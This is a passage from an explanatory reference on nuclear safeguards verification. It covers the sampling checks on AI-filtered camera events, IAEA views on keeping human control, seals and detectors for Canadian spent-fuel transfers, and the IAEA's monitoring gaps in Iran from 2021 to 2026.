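Inspectors can still check some of the set-aside events. If exactly one of the 689 mattered, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have about a 15 percent chance (100/689) of finding it. This estimate is this reference's own, based only on the two published figures, 700 and 11, and it assumes that inspectors recognize anything relevant when they see it.

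Checking that the misses are rare takes fewer pictures than finding a single one. One percent of 689 is just under seven events. If seven mattered, the probability that a random check of n events would include none of them is approximately

(1 − n/689)⁷.

This falls to 5 percent when n is about 240. Inspectors who checked about 240 events and found nothing relevant could therefore be 95 percent sure that no more than 1 percent of the events set aside were relevant. The table shows what different amounts of checking would achieve, and how much of the 98 percent saving would remain once the 11 flagged events are included.

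| Set-aside events checked | Chance of including a single relevant one | Most that could have mattered if the check finds none (95% confidence) | Reduction in events reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No limit from checking | 98% |
| 100 | 15% | 18 | 84% |
| 240 | 35% | 6 | 64% |
| 655 | 95% | 0 | 5% |

Inspectors can check that the software usually works and still keep most of the time it saves them, but ruling out even a single missed event would use up almost all of that time. Safeguards are closer to needing the stricter check, because one flask can hold many fuel assemblies, and an operator who wanted to divert material would try to make exactly one event go unnoticed.

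Inspectors could check fewer events per camera by pooling several cameras. Ten cameras like this one would produce 6,890 set-aside events, and checking about 290 of them, or 29 per camera, would support the same 1 percent limit for the group as a whole. But each camera has its own model, and all the misses could come from one that works badly. If one camera had a single missed event, a sample of 29 from that camera would have about a 4 percent chance of including it.

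Planting known events, as the Joint Research Centre did in its 2011 test of VideoZoom, would measure misses more directly. If a model caught all 59 planted events, inspectors could be 95 percent sure that it missed fewer than about 5 percent of events of that kind. That figure would not apply to kinds of events that nobody had thought to plant.

The old method can also miss relevant events, because an inspector working through 700 events, almost all of them irrelevant, gets tired. Suppose the inspector would notice 90 percent of relevant events in that full list, but 98 percent in a list of only 11. Software that passed on 97 percent of relevant events would then raise the overall detection rate from 90 to about 95 percent. Finding out whether Euratom's reviews have improved in this way requires measuring the miss rates of both the software and the inspector.

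Comparing the review with the operator's declaration would reveal a missed cask movement only if the operator had declared it. If the software sets aside an undeclared movement, nobody may ever look at it. An inspector judges the 11 flagged events, but nobody checks the other 689 unless the inspectorate requires it.

### Where the IAEA's workshop drew the line

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside AI specialists to Vienna to discuss what AI could do for safeguards. The IAEA's report on the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), says AI was already making the review of surveillance footage and the prioritizing of open-source information more effective. It also says AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. The report presents the participants' views and is not binding, but two IAEA directors wrote in the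 introduction that the workshop would inform the department's internal AI policies.

Several of the reasons are limits of AI at the time. According to the report, AI generates patterns from data without reasoning and cannot tell correlation from causation. The report also warns that poor training data lead to wrong or misleading results, and that people cannot always explain how a model reached its output. It calls hallucinations, which are plausible but completely wrong answers, an inevitable feature of generative AI at that stage.

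By late 2026 the leading models could work through long problems in many steps and correct their own mistakes, so the report's flat statement that AI does not reason no longer describes them well, nor does its listing of self-correction as a capability still emerging. Hallucinations remain a problem, though how often they occur varies greatly from one model to another. They were never the main concern for a cask classifier, which produces a score and no text. The warnings about training data and correlation still apply in full to the classifier, as the spectrograms that resembled curtains illustrate.

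Another reason does not depend on how capable AI is. Among the considerations specific to safeguards, the report lists the need to keep human control over the process and its findings and conclusions. A conclusion about a state can lead to a dispute between governments, and somebody has to be able to answer for it. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, took a similar position at the agency's first symposium on AI, in December 2025. NEI Magazine's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium* reports that he listed the analysis of surveillance footage among AI's current uses and said it still needed a human to make sure it was right.

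The line between sorting footage and recommending conclusions is less clear in practice than in the report. When software sets an event aside, it in effect classifies the event as irrelevant to safeguards, and the inspector's finding that nothing unusual happened rests partly on hundreds of these classifications. The IAEA workshop report says that AI outputs still need human validation and recommends quality control for as long as a system is in use. In the Euratom example, an inspector who looked only at the flagged events would validate 11 of 700 outputs.

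## Seals, radiation detectors and remote data in moving spent fuel to dry storage

A camera can record a cask leaving the pond, but it can't show whether the cask contains fuel or whether anyone opens the storage container years later. The IAEA uses radiation detectors and seals to check those things. Canada is a useful example of how they work together because the agency is partway through a program to add more equipment to fuel transfers there, and the national regulator publishes an account each year of what went wrong.

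CANDU reactors cost the IAEA more to safeguard than other designs because the agency has to verify fuel movements every day, as well as frequent transfers to dry storage (Whitlock and Trask, 2011). Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, put the flow at about 5,000 fuel bundles per reactor per year, or 14 a day. The bundles then spend seven to ten years in a pond. By 2016 Canada had more than 2,000 dry storage containers of these bundles, and operators were adding more every week. Only two states receive more IAEA inspection effort than Canada, according to Kent (2024) in *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors*.

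### The route from pond to store

The IAEA has relied heavily on unannounced inspections to verify these transfers. Kanasewich's *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* puts the number at about 30 a year. Under an "equipment-based approach", the agency now wants to install more cameras and unattended monitoring systems. It installed the first equipment in 2024, adding cameras above the spent fuel ponds at the two Bruce stations in Ontario, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024* (2025). Technical discussions about the other sites were continuing, and inspectors made 33 unannounced inspections that year.

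With all the equipment in place, a transfer would go roughly like this.

1. Detectors in the reactor building count the bundles as they leave the reactor for the pond.
2. Years later, the operator tells the IAEA when it will load fuel for dry storage, and cameras above the pond record the loading.
3. A neutron detector mounted on the cask records the radiation level during the journey, to show that nobody has changed the contents.
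4. At the store, a gamma detector records the fuel entering a concrete silo, while cameras cover the same movement.
5. Inspectors seal the silo or container and record its radiation profile.
6. Inspectors also turn up without warning at some loadings and transfers.

The detectors in steps 3 and 4 come from the IAEA's description of silos. At the Ontario stations, the fuel travels in the dry storage container itself, so the equipment there may differ.

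### What the detectors record

Some unattended detectors measure how much nuclear material is present, while others only register that something radioactive went past. Klosterbuer, Halbig and colleagues (1994), in *Continuous Remote Unattended Monitoring for Safeguards Data Collection Systems*, put the monitors for spent fuel movements in the second group. A jump in the reading is good evidence that spent fuel passed, but it does not show how much plutonium the fuel contained.

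Two detectors along the same path also show which way the fuel is moving, because it passes one before the other. Klosterbuer and colleagues describe an underwater pair at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant. Wenz, Menlove and colleagues document a monitor at Japan's Fugen reactor that combines neutron and gamma detectors at both ends of a transfer chute. It can distinguish fresh fuel from spent fuel and show its direction.

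A detector that takes one reading a second produces about 7.8 million readings in 90 days, the interval at which inspectors collected data from Darlington, another Ontario station, in the early 1990s. Klosterbuer and colleagues divide the processing into layers. Electronics beside the detector take the readings and discard any that are not statistically significant. A computer at the site stores the rest, and review software plots them so that the inspector can find the peaks. If the agency needs to know the quantity of material, another program calculates it. The IAEA then compares the result with its accounts and draws its own conclusions. Even with the plots, reviewing 30 to 90 days of data was slow, and the 1994 paper already proposed using neural networks to recognize the patterns.

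Discarding readings at the detector is riskier than filtering pictures, because the discarded readings can't be recovered, while pictures the filter skips stay on file.

### A transfer that the operator did not declare

Suppose a station declares two transfers for one week, on Tuesday and Thursday. The figures in this example are invented. A neutron detector on the route normally counts about 300 neutrons a minute. The random variation in such a count is about its square root, here 17, so software that flags anything more than five times that amount above normal has a threshold of

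300 + 5 × √300 ≈ 387.

Random variation alone would raise a one-minute count above this threshold less than once a year. At 02:14 on Wednesday the count jumps to 50,000, and the software marks an event.

The inspector, who may not see the event until weeks later, can check several things without contacting anyone.

- The record is authentic, no readings are missing, and the detector's clock agrees with the camera's. A clock that was a day fast would have turned Tuesday's transfer into Wednesday's.
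- A gamma detector jumped at the same moment. Contractors who examine welds often use gamma sources, but these emit hardly any neutrons, so they would not explain both signals.
- A second pair of detectors nearer the store jumped at 02:17, so the object was moving away from the pond.
- The camera's picture from 02:15 shows a transport cask.

The monitoring data now show that a cask, almost certainly containing spent fuel, moved toward the store on a night when the operator had declared no transfer. The data cannot show why, so the inspector asks the operator, who replies that the crew moved Thursday's cask a day early and nobody sent the notice.

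The inspector can test this explanation, because if it is true, no cask should have passed on Thursday. If the record shows two movements that week, it fits the explanation, and the operator's fault was failing to send a notice. If it shows three, the explanation doesn't fit, and the inspector has to find the extra cask, measure its contents and check what remains in the pond. If that doesn't settle the matter, it goes to the country officer and the state evaluation group as an unresolved anomaly.

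Software could do most of this work, including the comparison with the declared schedule. The human checkpoint is the inspector's decision to accept or reject the operator's account. An inspector who accepted the account without looking at Thursday's record would have completed that step without verifying it.

An inspection, rather than a detector, revealed a similar incident at Darlington. In January 2024 the IAEA found the results of an unannounced inspection there unsatisfactory. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which runs the site, had moved a dry storage container from the station to the waste facility earlier than it had declared, so the agency could not verify the shipment and lost continuity of knowledge. The agency asked to do follow-up checks, and in June it measured neutrons and gamma rays from the container. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reports that OPG did not need to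 do anything further.

The June measurement was evidence of what the container held in June, but it could not recreate a record of the journey. The five months in between also exceeded the IAEA's traditional three-month goal for detecting the diversion of spent fuel. But the agency can extend that goal to a year in states with the broader conclusion, which Canada has had since 2005.

### How the seals work

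A seal is evidence only about the joint it closes. If someone can cut through the side of the container and weld it up again, an intact seal on the lid proves very little. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training course from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, says that the container is as important as the seal and that the problem had not had enough attention. One reason is that the operator owns the container and specifies its design.

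The most common type is the metal cap seal, which the IAEA adopted in 1966 from a design that the US tax authority used. An inspector threads a wire through the closure and locks both ends inside a small metal cap. Every cap has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the agency records before issuing it. At the next check the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one back to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record. If the markings match and the cap is undamaged, it is the original and nobody has opened it.

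The weakness is that the inspector has left the site by the time anyone knows the result. If the seal turns out to be a forgery, the container has already been standing under a new seal. Someone might also cut and splice the wire without touching the cap. In 2013 researchers were still investigating an instrument to detect this.

Inspectors can verify a COBRA seal on the spot, but they have to travel to the container to do it. The seal's loop is a cable with many optical fibers, and closing the seal drives a blade through some of them at random. Light sent through the cable then makes a pattern that is extremely hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at each visit. A match shows that the seal is the same one and still intact. Radiation can affect the fibers, which is a drawback because the seal spends years next to spent fuel.

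An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a fiber loop at short intervals and stores the date, time and duration of every opening. It suits a door or container that people have to open regularly. The agency can read the seal remotely and may let the operator attach and detach it without an inspector present. Inspectors later compare the log with the operator's declared activities. The log doesn't show what went in or out, so the agency links these seals to cameras.

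The size of a seal's memory also matters. An older electronic seal, the VACOSS, stored up to 10 fiber-optic events. The IAEA's 1998 requirements called for space for 1,000, each with a time stamp and a serial number. Deleting an entry would leave a gap in the serial numbers.

Laser mapping needs no separate seal. A scanner records the surface of the weld that closes a container, and a later scan shows whether the weld has changed. Cutting a weld open and then reproducing every ridge is very difficult. The map covers only the weld, so the container's walls need some other check.

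Canadian dry storage containers have had both a metal seal and a COBRA seal, and the IAEA also records their radiation profiles. Gao and Desta report that applying and checking so many seals took too much of the agency's time to be sustainable in the longer term. Operators set aside areas where inspectors could seal more containers per visit, and the agency chose laser mapping to replace the metal seals in future. In 2024 OPG moved 57 containers to Darlington's store and inspectors made eight sealing visits there, or about seven containers per visit if they sealed only new arrivals.

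### Broken seals, power cuts and blocked access

When a seal breaks, the agency loses part of its evidence that nobody took anything, but the break does not show that someone did. The operator reports and explains the break, and the agency looks for evidence that does not depend on that seal, which is why each container has two kinds. Suppose accidents damaged 1 percent of each kind in a year. Among 2,000 containers, about 20 metal seals and 20 COBRA seals would fail, but if the failures were independent, both would fail on the same container only about once in five years. They are not quite independent, since a vehicle that hits a container can break both seals at once.

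If neither seal gives a clear result, the agency can measure the contents again. CANDU silos have tubes running down their length for this purpose. According to *Low-Cost, Low-Power Sensors for Monitoring CANDU Reactor Waste in Dry Storage Silos*, a first scan through these tubes records the silo's radiation profile, and later scans are the main way to verify that the fuel is still there and in the same positions.

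Comparing the scans takes some judgment because the radiation weakens with age. Cesium-137, the main source of gamma rays in old spent fuel, loses about a fifth of its activity in ten years, so an unchanged reading after that time would be suspicious. The bundles also shield one another, so a gamma detector in the tube can miss the removal of bundles from the inner positions of a storage basket. A neutron detector can pick up some of those removals. A repeat measurement therefore gives weaker assurance than an unbroken seal.

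Breakages and outages are ordinary events at these sites. The table lists examples from the Commission's report, the minutes of an October meeting of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2025), and OPG's list of events at waste facilities, *2025 All Reportable Events WMF* (2025).

| Date | Site | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | Darlington station | IAEA surveillance equipment lost power | The IAEA reviewed its data and found no effect on safeguards |
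| December 2024 | Pickering waste facility | A seal on IAEA equipment broke by accident | OPG reported it, and the regulator accepted its corrective actions |
| July–September 2025 | Pickering waste facility | A seal on a dry storage container broke | OPG listed it as a reportable event |
| 30 September 2025 | Bruce A station | An electrical fault affected the detectors that monitor fuel leaving two reactors | Power returned fully within two hours |

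How much a gap in monitoring matters depends on how quickly someone could have moved material during it. Moving a cask to dry storage can take a week or more, so a camera that is down for two hours will still record most of the operation. A bundle can leave a CANDU reactor much faster. At Bruce A, routine refueling was unlikely at the time because one of the two reactors was in a maintenance outage and the other was being rebuilt. A person has to know this and consider it along with the length of the gap.

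The equipment also transmits state-of-health data, such as battery voltage or a lost connection, so the agency can send a technician before the next inspection. At Darlington in the early 1990s, a separate processor monitored the detectors and sent fault messages to the IAEA's regional office almost immediately, but inspectors collected the detectors' measurements only every 90 days.

### Sending the data to Vienna

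Data links shorten that delay. In an early trial, the IAEA connected a Slovak nuclear power plant to its headquarters by satellite. Cameras at the reactor core and spent fuel pool took a picture every five minutes, and the agency downloaded the pictures and electronic seal data daily, instead of sending an inspector to collect them every three months. By 2022 the agency had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states.

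An inspector who carries a disk out of a sealed cabinet knows where the data came from, but with a data link the agency has to establish this some other way. Klosterbuer and colleagues divided the problem into confirming that the data came from the detector and confirming that all of the detector's data arrived. To confirm the source, the equipment digitally signs each record with a secret key, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. Someone could still delete a record or resend old ones with valid signatures, so the signature also covers serial numbers and time stamps, which expose both.

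Encryption keeps the data confidential but does not prove who sent them, so the agency needs both.

Sandia National Laboratories advises signing the data as close to the sensor as possible. The computers that store and forward the records can then be ordinary commercial machines, because any tampering with the records would be detectable. Where the signal leaves the sensor unsigned, the cable has to run through metal conduit, which an inspector examines by eye. None of this protects against someone who deceives the sensor itself, for instance by putting a photograph in front of the camera, because the resulting picture would still carry a valid signature.

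The IAEA's newer cameras have four separate channels, each with its own picture interval and triggers, so another inspectorate can keep its own data from the same camera. Sharing a camera saves money and space, but both inspectorates lose their pictures if it fails. When an operator attaches an electronic seal for the IAEA, the agency can trust the log of when the seal closed, but it still needs a camera, a detector or an inspector to know what was inside at that moment.

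Operators may also worry that if the IAEA can log in to its equipment to update software or fix a fault, someone could use the same connection to get into the plant's other systems. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* lists reluctance among states as one of the obstacles to sending more data remotely, along with security and the need for reliable power and communications. Smartt also expects demand to grow, because the number of casks in storage is already straining inspectorates.

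### What the links and the equipment save

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours, so this is a little more than one person's working year, not counting travel. The saving is modest for a system that by then spanned many countries.

Before the agency could send data securely over the internet, it paid for dial-up lines, satellite links and leased connections, which cost 10,000 dollars a month at some sites. If such a link replaced four trips a year, as in Slovakia, the agency paid 30,000 dollars in connection fees for each trip it avoided. Encrypted connections over the public internet are much cheaper, and most of the expense now goes to equipment and installation.

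Kanasewich expects the equipment-based approach in Canada to take five years and cost several million dollars, partly because stations of the same reactor type differ enough to need different equipment. The IAEA, the regulator and the operators have to negotiate who pays, and the equipment must not interfere with safe plant operation. As an illustration, if the program cost 5 million dollars and eliminated 15 inspections a year for 20 years, it would cost about 17,000 dollars per inspection avoided, not counting maintenance.

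It is uncertain whether the equipment will make inspectors' visits unnecessary. Kanasewich writes that it may reduce the need for inspectors to attend, whereas Kent, from the same regulator, describes it as a complement to unannounced inspections. The agency's total inspection days have tended to rise since 1980, even as data links spread, so the time it saved on collecting data probably went into other work. The equipment may still be worth the money. Sandia National Laboratories lists freeing staff for less routine work among the advantages of unattended equipment, along with lower radiation doses and less disruption for the operator.

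### What an unannounced inspector can notice

The IAEA gives the operator no notice of an unannounced inspection. It gives a little notice of a short-notice random inspection, but the operator cannot predict the date. Canada had 33 unannounced inspections and five short-notice random inspections in 2024. Some IAEA inspectors live in Toronto, which makes these visits much easier to arrange than from Vienna.

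Inspectors who arrive unannounced still need time to get from the gate to the fuel. At facilities inspected by ABACC, the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil, up to two hours can pass before they reach the place they want to see. Sandia National Laboratories and ABACC built a camera system to cover this delay. It takes pictures at short intervals, so it would record an operator who used the time to put things back in order.

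A few inspections can cover only a small share of the transfers. Darlington's station and waste facility had seven unannounced inspections between them in 2024, against 57 container transfers. If each inspection had covered one transfer chosen at random, any particular transfer would have had a 12 percent chance (7/57) of being among them. For an operator who interfered with several, the chance that inspectors would attend at least one is

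1 − C(57 − k, 7) / C(57, 7),

where k is the number of transfers with something wrong and C(n, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven out of n. With five such transfers the chance is about 49 percent, and with ten about 76 percent. These figures are upper limits, because some inspections cover other activities and an inspector might not recognize the problem.

They also depend on the operator to tell inspectors when transfers will take place. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reports that some operators gave late notice when they delayed or canceled a loading or transfer, which disrupted unannounced inspections. At Pickering, some inspections had unsatisfactory results because the waste facility had not provided correct information in time. Cameras and detectors that run continuously record a transfer whenever it happens, and the Commission expects the new equipment to reduce such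 failures.

The equipment would cover all 57 transfers, but it would record only the features someone had set it to record, which is the main objection to cutting back on visits. When inspectors came to Darlington at short notice on 29 April 2024, they could not reach all the fresh fuel intended for a rebuilt reactor, because the operator, OPG, kept the area closed to keep foreign objects out of the fuel. OPG offered other arrangements, but the IAEA could not meet its objectives and did not accept the result. Nobody had moved anything improperly, so a camera or detector would have had nothing to flag. The problem came to light because inspectors tried to do a check and could not.

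Designers choose a monitoring system's sensors to cover the diversion routes they have thought of. An inspector on site may come across one they missed, although inspectors come for a particular task and see only a small part of a large site for a few hours. The agency loses little if inspectors stop routinely attending transfers that equipment records well, but if it also cut unpredictable visits, it would lose one of the few ways to find out that the equipment is monitoring the wrong things.

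## Iran since 2021: recordings nobody could review, and a change an inspector found

Canadian operators let the IAEA collect its recordings, so the agency usually loses little when the power fails or a seal breaks there. In Iran, IAEA cameras ran for more than 15 months while the agency had no access to their pictures. The cameras were there under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and more monitoring than its safeguards agreement requires. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its commitments a year later. On 23 February 2021, under a new law, Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments, including the additional protocol.

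### Cameras that ran without anyone seeing the pictures

Two days earlier, Iran and the agency had reached a temporary understanding, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes. The equipment would keep running for up to three months, and the recordings would stay in Iran. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could review them and recover its continuity of knowledge. The two sides extended the understanding once, to 24 June. After that, Iran did not answer when the agency asked whether the understanding still applied, and the agency had only informal indications that its cameras were on.

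Under its standard practice, the IAEA must visit at least every three months to service equipment that does not transmit data to Vienna. In Iran, that deadline passed around 24 August 2021. Two weeks later, the agency reported that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly further. Iran then allowed servicing again. The storage media stayed in the country under the seals of both sides, as the IAEA (2021) explained that September.

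On a servicing visit, inspectors could establish that a camera worked, but not what it had recorded. Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, describes a case from 2022 in which IAEA cameras were running at Iran's new workshop for centrifuge parts at Esfahan, but without the recordings the agency could not confirm whether production had begun. Some older machines, which Iran had moved to Natanz, were still under IAEA seal, so the agency could tell that they were not operating. Inspectors can check a seal on the spot, whereas Iran was keeping the cameras' memory cards until it resumed the deal.

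### The missing recording from Karaj

The older machines came from a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between them. Four IAEA cameras covered the workshop. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the site on 23 June 2021. Iran removed the cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September.

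Inspectors found one camera destroyed, one severely damaged and two apparently intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among its remains. Inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three cameras and sealed them without examining them.

In December Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records, but Grossi doubted that the storage unit had simply vanished. An explosion that wrecks a camera could also destroy its memory, though it would probably leave some pieces. Inspectors didn't see the remains until more than ten weeks after the attack, so they could not tell what had been in the workshop that day.

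Meanwhile, no cameras were recording at Karaj. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that inspectors tried to enter once in September and twice in October to install new ones, and Iran turned them away each time. When Iran let the agency install replacements in December, the workshop had gone almost six months without cameras, and the agency could not rule out production during that time. Finding the lost recording would not have shown what happened in those months, because it could only have covered the time before the attack.

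### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove all monitoring equipment not covered by its safeguards agreement. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras, a device that continuously measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant, and a flow monitor at the Khondab heavy water plant. They stored the equipment in Iran under IAEA seal. Around 40 cameras covered by the agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

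According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the equipment was back within three to four weeks and the stored data were still under seal. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter measures. The first cameras went back after 11 months, in May 2023, at workshops in Esfahan, but the agency still could not see what they recorded.

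The limit was so short because the agency keeps track of centrifuge parts as a running total. It starts from a known stock, adds what the workshops make and subtracts what breaks. Suppose the known stock is N, the workshops can make at most r parts a month, and the cameras are off for g months. Leaving breakages aside, the true stock at the end is anywhere between

N and N + r × g.

In an invented example with a known stock of 1,000 rotors and a production capacity of 100 a month, the stock could be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,100 after a one-month monitoring gap, and from 1,000 to 2,100 after 11 months. New cameras stop this range from widening but do not narrow it. In Iran, the agency could not be sure of the monthly capacity either, because it could not rule out production well above what it had seen at the declared workshops.

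If the agency loses track of a silo of spent fuel, it can measure the radiation again. But a new rotor tube gives off no radiation, and the agency can count only the tubes that Iran shows it.

The recordings from before June 2022 were losing value too. The agency needs declarations to compare them with, and Iran had stopped declaring its production of these parts in February 2021. Following up also gets harder with time. An inspector who notices an odd delivery in last week's pictures can ask about it at the workshop, but two years later the crates and the people who unpacked them may be gone. The agency also does not know whether all the data are readable until someone opens the storage media.

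The Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a think tank in Washington, put the backlog at about 1.5 years of footage and said reviewing it would be an enormous task.

The arrangement was still better than switching the cameras off in 2021. It kept a quick return to the deal possible, and anyone who made undeclared parts in front of a running camera risked discovery later. That risk was no greater than the chance that Iran would eventually let the agency see the recordings.

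### What a new baseline would require

By February 2023 the agency had concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Uranium mills produce ore concentrate. Unknown stocks of concentrate and centrifuges would be most worrying together, because a state that also had a conversion plant could use them to enrich uranium at an undeclared site.

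The agency would instead need a new baseline, meaning a fresh starting count. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (28 February 2023) and later reports describe what establishing one would require.

- Iran would hand over the stored recordings, and the agency would check that they were intact, complete and accurate by comparing them with Iran's declarations.
- Iran would supply those declarations and all the related records.
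- The agency would test the records by other means, including the wider access that the additional protocol gives.
- The two sides would agree on special arrangements for the months in which no equipment was running.

Even then the agency expected significant uncertainty. It could not rule out that Iran had made far more of these items before the baseline than inspectors had ever observed. Other sources helped only a little. For example, the agency could tell from commercial satellite images that the heavy water plant was operating, but not how much it produced.

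### The change at Fordow

Inspectors still had regular access to Iran's enrichment plants, because the safeguards agreement covers them. At one of these plants, Fordow, Iran ran two cascades of 166 advanced centrifuges each. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected by pipes, in which uranium gas becomes more enriched at each stage. In November 2022 Iran declared that it would connect the two cascades and use them to enrich uranium from 5 percent to up to 60 percent. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November, and the agency began to inspect the plant more often.

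On 21 January 2023 inspectors carried out an unannounced inspection at Fordow, where "unannounced" can mean up to two hours' notice. The feed and the declared product were the same as before, but the cascades were connected in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared. The 60 percent product now came out of the other cascade, whose modified pipework makes it easier to reconfigure. According to the IAEA's report of 1 February 2023, Iran later said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

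The agency told Iran in writing that Article 45 of its safeguards agreement required it to declare such a change in advance. Advance notice gives the agency time to adapt its checks.

Iran rejected the finding in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023). Iran wrote that the design questionnaire, in which it describes the plant to the agency, had covered this way of operating for months. It also said that the inspector had misunderstood it and sent Vienna an incorrect report, and that the inspectors had cleared up the matter on site on 25 January.

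The IAEA reported that on 25 January Iran provided an updated questionnaire reflecting the new arrangement, but Iran said in its note that the questionnaire had not changed. Later IAEA reports date the update to 25 February, without explaining the difference. The questionnaire is confidential, so outsiders cannot check which account is correct. On 4 March the IAEA again told the Board that the change was contrary to Iran's obligations.

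In *Non-Proliferation Treaty Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2023), France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) stressed that Iran had made the change immediately after an inspection and revised its declaration only after being caught. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Iran meant to hide anything. The operator knew that inspectors could return at any time, yet left the new connection in place.

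By Iran's dates, the agency found the change within five days. Inspectors could easily have missed a shorter one. If unannounced inspections came at random, once every five days on average, the chance of at least one during a change lasting d days would be

1 − e^(−d/5).

That is 18 percent for a change lasting one day, 63 percent for five days and 95 percent for 15 days.

### Particles enriched to 83.7 percent

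The day after the discovery, during a routine monthly check, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant samples its product. A laboratory analyzed the microscopic particles in these samples and found that some contained up to 83.7 percent uranium-235, far above the declared 60 percent and close to the 90 percent usually described as weapons grade.

When the agency asked for an explanation, Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60 percent production in November, or while staff were replacing a feed cylinder. Iran had also reported fluctuations when it first enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, and IAEA samples then showed up to 63 percent. That overshoot was 3 percentage points, compared with almost 24 at Fordow, so the earlier episode is only limited support for Iran's explanation.

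On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected Fordow's 60 percent product since November and found its contents enriched to no more than 60 percent. This was useful evidence about how much uranium enriched above that level had gone into the cylinder. Suppose it held 20 kilograms, roughly what the plant had produced by mid-February. If about 84 grams had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at 60 percent, the average would have been 0.1 percentage points higher, at 60.1 percent (0.084/20 × 23.7). More could have gone unnoticed if the rest was slightly below 60 percent. The sample could not provide evidence about material that never reached the cylinder.

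Iran also supplied operating data, which the agency compared with its own results. On 30 March the agency wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran was accumulating uranium enriched above 60 percent. It added that it could not confirm that no material had been diverted until after the annual inventory check. Inspectors did this check around the beginning of May, and the agency was still evaluating it when it issued its report of 31 May 2023.

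"Not inconsistent" means the data did not contradict the explanation, which is weaker than confirming it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) objected that the agency gave no details of its findings. The agency's decision to stop asking was a human checkpoint, and the published reports give the outcome but explain very little of the reasoning.

### What the equipment at Fordow could have shown

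The reports on the discovery mention no camera or detector that registered the new connection. Fordow had no continuous enrichment monitor in January 2023. The IAEA (2023) told the Board in June that it had installed the site's first one, to detect variations in enrichment more quickly. The table compares what each kind of evidence could contribute.

| Evidence | Use at Fordow | What it could show | What it could miss |
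|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No report of one recording the change | People working on the pipes | Where the gas flowed after someone turned a valve |
| Continuous enrichment monitor | Installed by June 2023 | When enrichment rose, and for how long | A new connection that left the product at 60 percent |
| Unannounced inspection | 16 and 21 January | How the cascades were connected that day | A change that the operator reversed between visits |
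| Environmental sample | 22 January | Traces of higher enrichment | When it happened, and how much material there was |
| Sample from the product cylinder | 26 February | The average enrichment of the collected product | Material that went elsewhere |

A monitor would therefore have been most useful for testing Iran's explanation. It might have recorded either a brief jump in November or a period of higher enrichment too long to call "fluctuations." It probably would not have revealed the new connection, because finding that required someone to check the pipes against the declared design.

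Such an inspector also needs to know the plant. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement allows this, but the IAEA told the Board that the withdrawal directly and seriously affected verification, particularly at the enrichment plants.

### No access to the bombed sites since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the agency called off the visit when Israel began attacking Iran that morning. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. According to the IAEA (2025), this was the first complete suspension of inspections since Iran's safeguards agreement took effect.

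The attacks hit seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material, and the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the material there. The IAEA reported in November 2025 that inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The remaining 8 kilograms were an estimate. By early December 2026 the agency had missed about 17 of its monthly checks on this material.

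Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August 2025 and to four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, but not to the bombed sites. Renewed fighting stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026. The IAEA (2026) told the Board in June that it had just resumed inspections at Bushehr. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had been nowhere else in Iran in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

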